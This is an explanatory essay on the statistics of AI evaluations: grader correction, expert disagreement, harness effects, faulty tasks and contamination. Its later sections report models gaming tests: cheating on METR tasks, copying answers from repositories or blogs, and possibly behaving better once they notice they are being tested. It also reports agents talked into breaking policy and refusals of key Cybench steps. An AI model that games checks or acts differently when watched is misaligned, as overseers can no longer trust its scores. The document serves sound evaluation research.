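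Miller computes the adjustment from the data by adding up the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjustment raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on another reading test it barely changed. The size of the correction is therefore hard to guess without the question-level results. Safety tests are prone to this problem because evaluators can easily turn a few requests into many prompts. Fifty harmful requests put through 20 jailbreak templates make 1,000 prompts, but the test still samples only 50 requests and 20 methods of attack.

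### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know whether a new model is more dangerous than its predecessor. They should give both models the same questions and analyse the differences in score question by question. If A and B are the two models' scores on a question, the variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so the more strongly the scores are correlated across questions, the more of the variance from question difficulty cancels.

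Suppose the old model scored 45 per cent on the 200 biology questions and the new one scored 52. Both models got the same 80 questions right, the new model alone got another 24, and the old model alone got another 10. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 7-point rise has a standard error of 5.0 points and could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question reduces the standard error to 2.9 points and gives a 95 per cent interval of 1 to 13 points. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a software package for small evaluations, also favours intervals on paired differences.

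Repeated runs help a paired comparison much more than a single model's score, because pairing removes task variance but leaves run variance. Wang measured both across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run variance was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each answer once must differ by about 11 points before an unpaired test can tell them apart. Pairing and averaging over many runs together cut that to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and the analysis ignores grouping, so the pattern may not hold for tests of deception or refusal.

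These formulas also let an evaluator choose the size of a test in advance. To detect a true difference δ between two models 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, Miller's formula requires

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A/k + σ²_B/k)/δ²

where ω² is the task variance that remains after pairing, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' run variances, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². If success rates are evenly spread and correlate at 0.5 between the models, ω² is 1/12. A test of 200 questions can then detect a difference of about 13 points with one answer each and 7 points with ten. Detecting 3 points takes about 730 questions even with no run variance at all. (Miller prints 969, having put ω² at 1/9, which does not follow from the stated assumptions.) Tests in which a model carries out long tasks with tools are usually much smaller than this. Wang notes that one of the leading ones,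 Terminal-Bench, has fewer than 100 tasks.

### Failures nobody has seen

When a model has not failed in any trial, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. The developer can instead calculate an upper bound from the chance of seeing no failures. If the model fails with probability p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent trials, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which it equals 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. Since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n, so 300 trials without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1 per cent at that confidence level.

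To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 47,000 trials, and if it fails twice, about 63,000. Even a model that meets the limit may well not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the developer allows, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

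A developer can run 30,000 trials by computer, but making the trials independent is much harder. Suppose the developer writes 300 scenarios and runs each 100 times. Suppose also that the model always fails in 1 of every 200 scenarios the developer might have written, and never fails in the others. The true failure rate is then 50 times the limit, yet there is a 22 per cent chance (0.995³⁰⁰) that the 300 scenarios include none that cause failure and the model passes all 30,000 trials. For failures that depend on the scenario, the 30,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 300 independent ones.

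The evaluation also depends on a grader, human or automated, to recognise failures. A grader that catches only half of them doubles the number of clean trials needed, and one that wrongly flags 3 per cent of harmless responses would raise about 900 false alarms in 30,000 trials.

### Correcting for the grader

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If a proportion π of all responses is truly harmful, the proportion flagged is

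q = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as graders. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 4 per cent of responses, the corrected rate of harmful responses is 0.01/0.87, or about 1.15 per cent. Out of 10,000 responses, about 115 are harmful. The grader flags about 103 of these and 297 of the 9,885 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are false.

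At low rates the answer depends almost entirely on specificity. If the true specificity is 0.96 instead of 0.97, the corrected rate is zero. If it is 0.98, the corrected rate is 2.3 per cent. Evaluators learn Se and Sp from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled, so they need to carry the uncertainty of both into the result. To a first approximation, with independent samples,

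Var(π) ≈ [Var(q) + π²Var(Se) + (1 − π)²Var(Sp)]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the 4 per cent comes from 2,000 responses, the sensitivity from 100 harmful responses and the specificity from 200 harmless ones. The standard error of the corrected rate is then 1.5 points, and the 95 per cent interval, cut off at zero, runs from 0 to 4.0 per cent. Nearly nine tenths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity estimate. Labelling ten times as many harmless responses would lower the upper limit to 2.5 per cent, while labelling ten times as many harmful ones would barely change the interval. When failures are rare, the developer should therefore use most of its labels on ordinary, harmless responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a way of dividing the labels between the two groups to shorten the interval.

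A poor grader magnifies errors in the numerator because it makes the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, smaller. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. With a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.8, it is 0.5, which doubles every error in the numerator.

The correction also fails if the grader behaves differently on the tested model than it did on the calibration set. For example, a new model might be exactly as harmful as the old one, at 1.15 per cent, but write in a style that lowers the grader's specificity from 0.97 to 0.96. The grader would then flag 5.0 per cent of its responses, and a developer that reused the old calibration would get a corrected rate of 2.3 per cent and conclude that the new model is twice as harmful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that this bias can become severe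 when the correction's denominator is small. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, would require a fresh calibration sample for every candidate, because an update can change how well the grader agrees with the reference. Lonkar's case rests on theory and simulation, but the arithmetic above is reason enough to take it seriously. Replacing the grader between model generations causes the same kind of problem.

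### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference also corrects for grader error, without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The automatic grader scores a large number N of responses. People then label a random sample of n further responses from the same model, which the grader also scores. The estimate is the grader's average score over the N responses, plus the average of (human label − grader's score) over the n. The second average corrects for the grader's bias, so the estimate is unbiased relative to the human labels however inaccurate the grader is. An inaccurate grader only widens the confidence interval, because the variance is roughly Var(grader)/N + Var(human − grader)/n.

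Combining automatic and human labels works very well for common behaviours. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's responses flatter the user, the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity as before, and the developer has 10,000 automatic labels and 1,000 human ones. The human labels alone would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Combining the two sets would reduce it to 0.9 points, about the same as using 3,000 human labels alone.

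When the harm rate is 1.15 per cent, the same method increases the standard error from 0.34 percentage points with human labels alone to 0.58, because the grader's false alarms are more common than the harm and add more noise than information. Statisticians can correct this by giving the grader's labels a weight below 1, estimated from the data. The best weight here is about 0.23, which reduces the error to 0.30 points, slightly lower than with human labels alone.

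The grader helps more if people use it to choose which responses to read. Out of 10,000 responses, people could check all 400 that the grader flagged and a random 600 of the 9,600 that it passed. This takes the same 1,000 human labels but about halves the standard error, to 0.17 percentage points. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many harmful responses the grader missed. If none of the 600 is harmful, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.5 per cent of the unflagged responses could still be harmful. That is 48 responses, in addition to the roughly 103 flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

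### How good the automatic graders are

Evaluators usually report how well a grader agrees with people. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, is nearly useless for rare harms. If 1.15 per cent of responses are harmful, a grader that never flags anything agrees 98.85 per cent of the time with a human who labels every response correctly. Kappa, a common alternative, divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so this grader would score 0. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion in the whole field may be lower.

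In an unreviewed preprint by Gurram, which Caban cites, two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A program that searched answers for particular strings agreed with each of them at only 0.049. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, reached 0.567, and a panel of three models reached 0.432. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also found that a single grader slightly outperformed a panel when grading replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. Averaging removes errors that graders make independently, but language models may well make many of the same errors.

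Graders can also be very consistent without being right. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four language models and a group of clinicians rated simulated conversations with users who might be at risk of suicide. Each model's ratings were almost perfectly consistent over five runs (0.92 to 0.98), but agreement among the four models was only 0.78. When GPT-4o disagreed with the clinicians, it most often assigned "High Potential for Harm" to a reply they considered best practice. Such errors inflate the measured harm rate, which is safer than understating it. But training a model against this grader could make the model worse, as training for refusals can.

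*VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the evaluation used in that study, reports agreement of 0.77 between clinicians and at least 0.77 between clinicians and language models, and concludes that the graders are fit for the purpose. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) reports weaker results for four language models that rated the safety of other models' replies. Their consistency with human ratings ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, and all four fell in the study's "poor" category. However, the intervals are very wide because each grader assessed only nine models, and the weakest grader's interval ran from 0.08 to 0.70.

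Three language models helped to code the 55 papers in Caban's own survey, and they had to quote the sentence that supported each code. Between 8 and 10 per cent of their quotations did not appear in the paper. The models agreed well with Caban and one another about which statistic a paper reported, but much less about whether the statistic suited the design. Safety graders are likewise likely to be better at checking whether a response contains a named reagent than at judging whether it would help an attacker.

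Caban proposes a minimum agreement of 0.80 for any scoring that decides a release. But kappa depends on how common the harm is, so a fixed minimum is unreliable. The grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 has a kappa of 0.88 when 40 per cent of responses are harmful and 0.39 when 1.15 per cent are. Kappa also can't be used in the correction formula. A developer should publish the counts used to calculate it: how many responses people called harmful, how many they called harmless, and how many of each the grader flagged.

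The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance agreed between national AI institutes, recommends that evaluators validate automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample needs to be representative because specificity measured on obviously harmless responses will overstate specificity on the borderline responses a real test produces. The guidance mainly concerns capability tests and explicitly excludes tests of safeguards and propensities, which involve some of the hardest grading judgements. NIST's draft on the same subject, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was open for comment until the end of March 2026.

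### When the experts disagree

Every correction so far treats the human label as the truth. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with three certified psychiatrists. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist rated 360 responses from four language models to invented mental health prompts, using eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses. For a single psychiatrist, it ranged from 0.087, for whether the response was clear about the limits of an AI, to 0.295, for active listening. It was 0.186 for severity of harm and 0.161 for likelihood of harm. By the convention the paper follows, values below 0.40 are poor.

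These figures make the disagreement among raters look somewhat worse than it is. An intraclass correlation falls when the items being rated are similar, even if raters disagree no more than before, and the 360 replies from four modern chatbots may have been fairly similar. Individual ratings differed from the panel's mean by only about half a point on average. Disagreement was greater for replies about suicidal thoughts (0.60 points) than for replies about attention deficit disorder (0.46), a statistically significant but small difference on a five-point scale. The abstract describes suicide and self-harm as the most contested category, but the detailed results show slightly more disagreement over replies that reinforce hallucinations.

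The psychiatrists also disagreed in a consistent direction, which should worry an evaluator more. One scored higher than another in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in only 15 per cent. Interviews suggested that this was because they had different priorities. One psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while another cared most about whether the reply would lead the person to seek help. If the disagreement were random, averaging the scores would reduce it. The pooled correlation rises from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for the average of three, and by the usual formula it would reach 0.80 with eleven. But Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging different clinical philosophies produces a compromise that none of the psychiatrists holds.

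Agreement between raters also depends on what evaluators ask them. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated the same 449 days of conversation between chatbots and a simulated user. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 on how far the chatbot had recognised the problem, but 0.17 on whether it had referred the user to help. The clinicians who reached 0.77 in the suicide-risk study used a rubric that its designers had narrowed and arranged as a sequence of questions. Narrower questions increase agreement but can leave out what raters consider important.

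Even small human error rates can badly distort a calibration when harm is rare. Suppose 115 of 10,000 responses are harmful, and people correctly recognise 95 per cent of those but also label 2 per cent of the harmless ones harmful. They will label about 307 responses harmful, and most of those labels will be wrong. If the automatic grader's mistakes are independent of theirs, it will flag only about 104 of the 307, so its sensitivity will appear to be 34 per cent when it is really 90. The correction formula will then return 3.1 per cent, the rate at which these people label responses harmful, instead of the true 1.15. Prediction-powered inference would give the same wrong answer. If people and the grader make the same mistakes, for instance because both label a confident but useless laboratory protocol harmful, the grader will look better than it is.

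A second, more careful human review can reduce errors of that kind, but it won't settle a disagreement about standards. One of the psychiatrists gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for clarity about the limits of an AI, while another gave nothing below a 3. If a release gate had required at least a 3 on that scale, at least 92 per cent of the responses would have failed under the first psychiatrist and none under the second. The developer should then publish the result under each standard, because an average would hide that whether the model passes depends on the choice of expert.

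## What else moves the score

Even if every expert agreed on what counts as a right answer, the biological test's score could change for reasons unrelated to biology. Suppose the developer asks the model the same 200 questions again, but requires each answer in a fixed layout that a program can read, and the score falls from 52 per cent to 40. The model's knowledge of biology has not changed, so the test is responding to the layout, much as the carbon monoxide detectors responded to ethanol.

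A simple equation describes this cross-sensitivity:

score = aθ + Σ b_j z_j + error

Here θ is the construct, and a is how strongly the score responds to it. Each z_j is the level of an unwanted factor, and b_j is how strongly the score responds to that factor. The detectors that read between 11 and 283 ppm in ethanol vapour at 1,000 ppm had a b for ethanol between 0.011 and 0.283. For a choice between two layouts, z is 0 or 1, and b is how many points the score changes when the developer switches. Repeating the test averages out only the error term, so a developer that always uses the fixed layout could get a very consistent score that is 12 points too low.

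### Estimating the unwanted effects

The simplest way to estimate b_j is to change one factor, hold the rest fixed, and compare the two sets of answers question by question. This works well if each factor has the same effect whatever the others are, but often its effect depends on them. The table shows invented scores for the biological test with two answer formats and two harnesses, one of which lets the model search a library of documents.

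| | Plain harness | Harness with search |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text answers | 52 | 68 |
| Fixed layout | 40 | 44 |

Starting from 52, the fixed layout costs 12 points and the search tool adds 16. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would give 56. The actual score is 44, perhaps because the model writes longer answers after a search and these break the layout. The missing 12 points are an interaction, which needs its own term. With z₁ = 1 for the fixed layout and z₂ = 1 for search,

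score = 52 − 12z₁ + 16z₂ − 12z₁z₂

A developer that changed one factor at a time would have stopped after three scores and never seen the 44. Testing every combination, called a factorial design, takes a lot of data because an interaction is calculated from four scores. If each score has a standard error of 3.5 points and they are independent, the interaction has a standard error of 7, so even a 12-point interaction could be chance. Using the same questions for every combination reduces that error. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching 128 with seven factors that have two settings each. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the seven separate effects, but only if the interactions are small enough to ignore.

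The 95 per cent interval around the original score ran from 45 to 59. The other three scores all fall outside it, and one is above the experts' score of 60. Averaging the four scores would be a mistake in a test of dangerous capability, because an attacker can choose the combination that works best.

A developer can also detect unwanted effects without knowing their cause, by testing something that lacks the construct. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with the airline part of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents (models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps). Some of the simulated customers want things the airline forbids, and the agent passes those tasks if it leaves the booking database unchanged. As a result, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, while one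 built on GPT-4o passed 35 per cent. Because θ was zero for the agent that did nothing, all 38 points came from the instrument. In the biological test, the developer could remove the photographs. If the model did just as well without them, those questions would not be testing whether it can read a photograph.

### Prompts, harnesses and servers

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, says that small differences in wording can change a score a great deal and recommends using several kinds of prompt for each task. Its example compares a question about making an explosive device with one about homemade fireworks, but these are different requests, and a model might be right to treat them differently. To measure sensitivity to wording alone, the evaluator needs paraphrases that experts agree have the same meaning.

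Automatic graders that expect a particular answer format have caused errors of several points or more. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered measured performance by 5.3 per cent. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that an overly strict numerical tolerance led one benchmark to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 per cent. Format effects also vary between models. A grader that looks for "Answer:" will favour a model that usually begins its last line with that word over one that does not, even if their answers are otherwise the same.

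The largest measured effects come from harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a capability benchmark made of puzzle games, in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for the same model on the same day. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, got the lower score with its Standard harness, under which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, so the results form a factorial design:

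| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, with 62.7 at the maximum setting and 99.9 at "high". The harness effect is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the adapter, partly because scores near 100 have little room to rise.

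An earlier OpenAI model showed the same pattern. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, stopped showing the model its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it advises customers to use these settings in its own interface. But ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later tested Astra, and those tests support the claim that the settings matter.

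ARC Prize keeps both harnesses because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer. The adapter better shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A release decision about misuse needs the adapter result, since an attacker who uses the company's product gets those features automatically. People can easily confuse the two. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, still a very large improvement.

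The server that runs a model can also affect its score. Several companies may host the same openly available model with different numerical precision, limits on conversation length or default settings. A slow server can lower a score when a time limit cuts runs short. Kirgis and colleagues found that small differences in efficiency then produce large differences in accuracy. An evaluator can estimate the server's effect by sending the same questions to two hosts in random order over the same few days. The report should name the host, model version and settings, since a score for "the model" could otherwise refer to any of these setups.

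### When a safety score follows general capability

A developer can vary a prompt or a harness at will but not a model's general capability, so researchers instead compare many models to see whether the more capable ones get higher safety scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this with 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*. They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation and gave each model a single capability score. They then calculated how well the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

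The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation among the capability benchmarks themselves, which was about 0.68. Ren and colleagues argue that benchmarks like these make it easy to pass off gains in capability as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". Correlations for three tests of bias were weaker, between −0.37 and 0.33. The correlation for a test of sycophancy was −0.67, meaning that more capable models were more likely to repeat the answer the user preferred.

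With only 26 models, these correlations are imprecise. If the models count as independent, the 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a benchmark that Ren and colleagues class as having a low correlation (below 0.40) could well have a true correlation above that limit. The correlations of 0.8 are more precise, with intervals from about 0.6 to 0.9.

A benchmark's scoring formula can affect results as much as its questions. To test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, researchers often use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of the mismatch alone correlated with accuracy at 0.20. The Brier score includes the mismatch, but it also improves when a model answers more questions correctly,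 and this accounts for most of the difference in scores between models.

An obvious reply is that some safety properties really do improve with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and a model can hardly avoid a misconception without knowing the truth. The equation shows why correlation cannot settle the matter. Let z be general capability, and suppose the true safety property is θ = cz + u, where c is how much safety genuinely improves with capability and u is everything else that affects it, such as safety training. Substituting this into the equation for the score gives

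score = (ac + b)z + au + error

Comparing models of different capability reveals only the sum ac + b, so a benchmark that wrongly rewards capability (large b) looks the same as one that correctly records a real improvement (large c). To distinguish the two cases, an evaluator needs models that differ in safety but not in capability, such as two copies of one model with and without safety training. A benchmark that responds to u should give such models different scores.

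How much a score's correlation with general capability matters depends on the claim. A company that says its new safety training worked has to show more improvement than capability alone would bring, but it can use the raw rate to estimate how often its model will mislead users, whatever the cause. In a test of dangerous capability, a high correlation is not in itself a flaw, since a model that knows more in general probably knows more about pathogens.

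Later work suggests that good conduct does not necessarily come with capability. Kirgis and colleagues used τ-bench to test how often simulated customers could talk an agent into breaking company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the benchmark's usual measure, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often, though the comparison covers only 13 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is much more capable than either, cheated more often on METR's software tasks than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness.

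### Faulty tasks

Some tasks give the wrong result whatever the harness or the model. The best evidence comes from capability benchmarks, mostly in programming and mathematics. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found material faults in 59.4 per cent of them (82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set), including tests that rejected correct solutions. The share of faulty tasks in the full set could be higher than 16 per cent, but it is probably well below 59.4, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with. If correct solutions to all 82 failed, a model that solved every task correctly would score about 84 per cent. The leading models had already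 reached 80.9.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it maintains. Experts had built all three benchmarks with some care, and OpenAI had paid people to check SWE-bench Verified before publishing it. OpenAI notes that it uses such measurements in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, where flawed tasks can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

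Removing faulty tasks can nearly double a benchmark score. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had faults in the database or the grading. The benchmark's usual measure is the proportion of tasks an agent completes on every one of several attempts, five in this study. Averaged over 13 models, it rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent when the researchers dropped the faulty tasks, which implies that the models scored about 1.6 per cent on those tasks.

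That correction probably overstates the improvement. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lowered the score than errors that raised it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same bias. Both benchmarks also contain errors that raise scores. The do-nothing agent passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks, and Zhu and colleagues cite research showing that agents can pass 5.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes. An auditor who wants to correct a score should check random samples of both passes and failures. Checking only failures makes sense if the only concern is that the test understates a danger.

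Zhu and colleagues turned such problems into a checklist with three parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third part covers reporting, such as whether the developers disclose known faults and give measures of uncertainty. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting.

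Some of the errors raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code written for graphics processors, overstated the rate of correct programs by about 31 points because it tried too few kinds of input. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs, understated one agent's score on its web-browsing section by 28 points because real websites had changed since its designers wrote the tasks. An agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs, but this doesn't show how much real models' scores were inflated. The ten benchmarks were chosen for popularity and range, so the seven-in-ten figure may not hold for evaluations in general.

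There is less evidence about safety tests, and most of it concerns individual faults. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites, comes closest to the cyber evaluations used in release decisions. One of its checks counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Another flaw let agents pass by a shortcut. Fixing the problems the checklist revealed reduced the overestimate by 33 points. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, had error messages containing the word "benchmark". A model could have learned from them that it was being tested, and might have behaved better as a result. These two cases are not enough to estimate how many tasks in a typical safety test are faulty,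 and outsiders cannot count the faults in private tests.

### Contamination

A model may also pass a test because it saw the tasks in training and remembers the answers. OpenAI gave this contamination as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. It also cited faulty tasks, which can cause failures that don't reflect the model's ability.

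An evaluator who knows which questions have leaked can estimate the effect on the score. Suppose 40 of the 200 biology questions appeared on a public website last year. The model gets 34 of these right (85 per cent) and 70 of the other 160 (44 per cent), for a total score of 52 per cent. The 41-point gap might arise because the leaked questions are easier, which the developer can check by running an older model, trained before the leak. If that model does 2 points better on the 40 questions than on the rest, the leak accounts for about 39 of the 41 points. The leaked questions make up a fifth of the test, so the leak adds about 8 points to the total score, and without it the model would have scored about 44 per cent.

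This method assumes that a question's ease affects both models equally, and that the developer has found every leak. Keeping part of the test secret is safer. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some prompts so that outsiders can judge their quality, and withholding the rest. If a model does much better on the published questions than on secret ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned from the published ones.

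Some agents find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Kirgis and colleagues mention cybersecurity agents that found the answers to their challenges in online blogs. Secret questions reduce this risk but do not remove it, because an agent with enough access may find the answer in the test environment.

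### How to score cheating

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. How evaluators score such runs can matter more than everything else in the analysis. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it calculated the time horizon in three ways:

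| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | not given |

All three estimates use the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The confidence interval for the lowest ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it reflects only chance variation under one scoring rule, not the effect of choosing a different rule.

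The estimates are so far apart because METR has few long tasks. It fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so a few results at that end can move the crossing point a long way. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Discarding them also biases the estimate if the model tends to cheat on tasks it cannot do honestly, because most of those runs would otherwise have been failures.

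METR's usual rule, counting cheating as failure, gives the time horizon the model demonstrated by legitimate work. But the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating, so this is the less cautious rule for a release gate concerned with dangerous capability. Counting cheating as success gives an upper figure that partly reflects flaws in the test. Some people argue that these successes should count because an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown real ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that an evaluation is supposed to predict performance elsewhere, where the same shortcut may not exist. That seems right for most software tasks, but in a test of hacking skill, breaking into the grading system may be the kind of ability the evaluator wants to measure.

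METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the existing state of the art. It noted that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. A developer could therefore raise or lower its model's time horizon by rewriting the instructions, without changing what the model can do.

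Other models cheat too. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with public ones, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reports in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agent had cheated in at least 16 per cent of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. If a model appeared to succeed in half of its attempts at such tasks and 16 per cent of those successes were false, its honest success rate would be 42 per cent. The true share of cheating may be higher, because METR can count only the cheating it detects.

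### Reading the transcripts

The evaluators could not have calculated these percentages from scores alone. They had to read the transcripts or have a program read them. A transcript, also called a log, records what an agent was told, what it did, what its tools returned and sometimes its reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot trust an agent's score without checking the transcripts.

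Dubois and colleagues, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, advise on which runs to read. Suspicious cases include successes after very few steps, which may indicate a shortcut, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. They also flag runs that stopped at a time or length limit, which may point to a fault in the harness. They recommend reading some runs from each category of result, which helps avoid the bias of checking only failures.

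Dubois and colleagues give the example of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges that they ran ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low, so they read a few of the failed attempts and found that the model had sometimes refused a key step as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found some of these refusals but missed many others, because models word their refusals in many different ways. They concluded that they needed a language model to read the transcripts.

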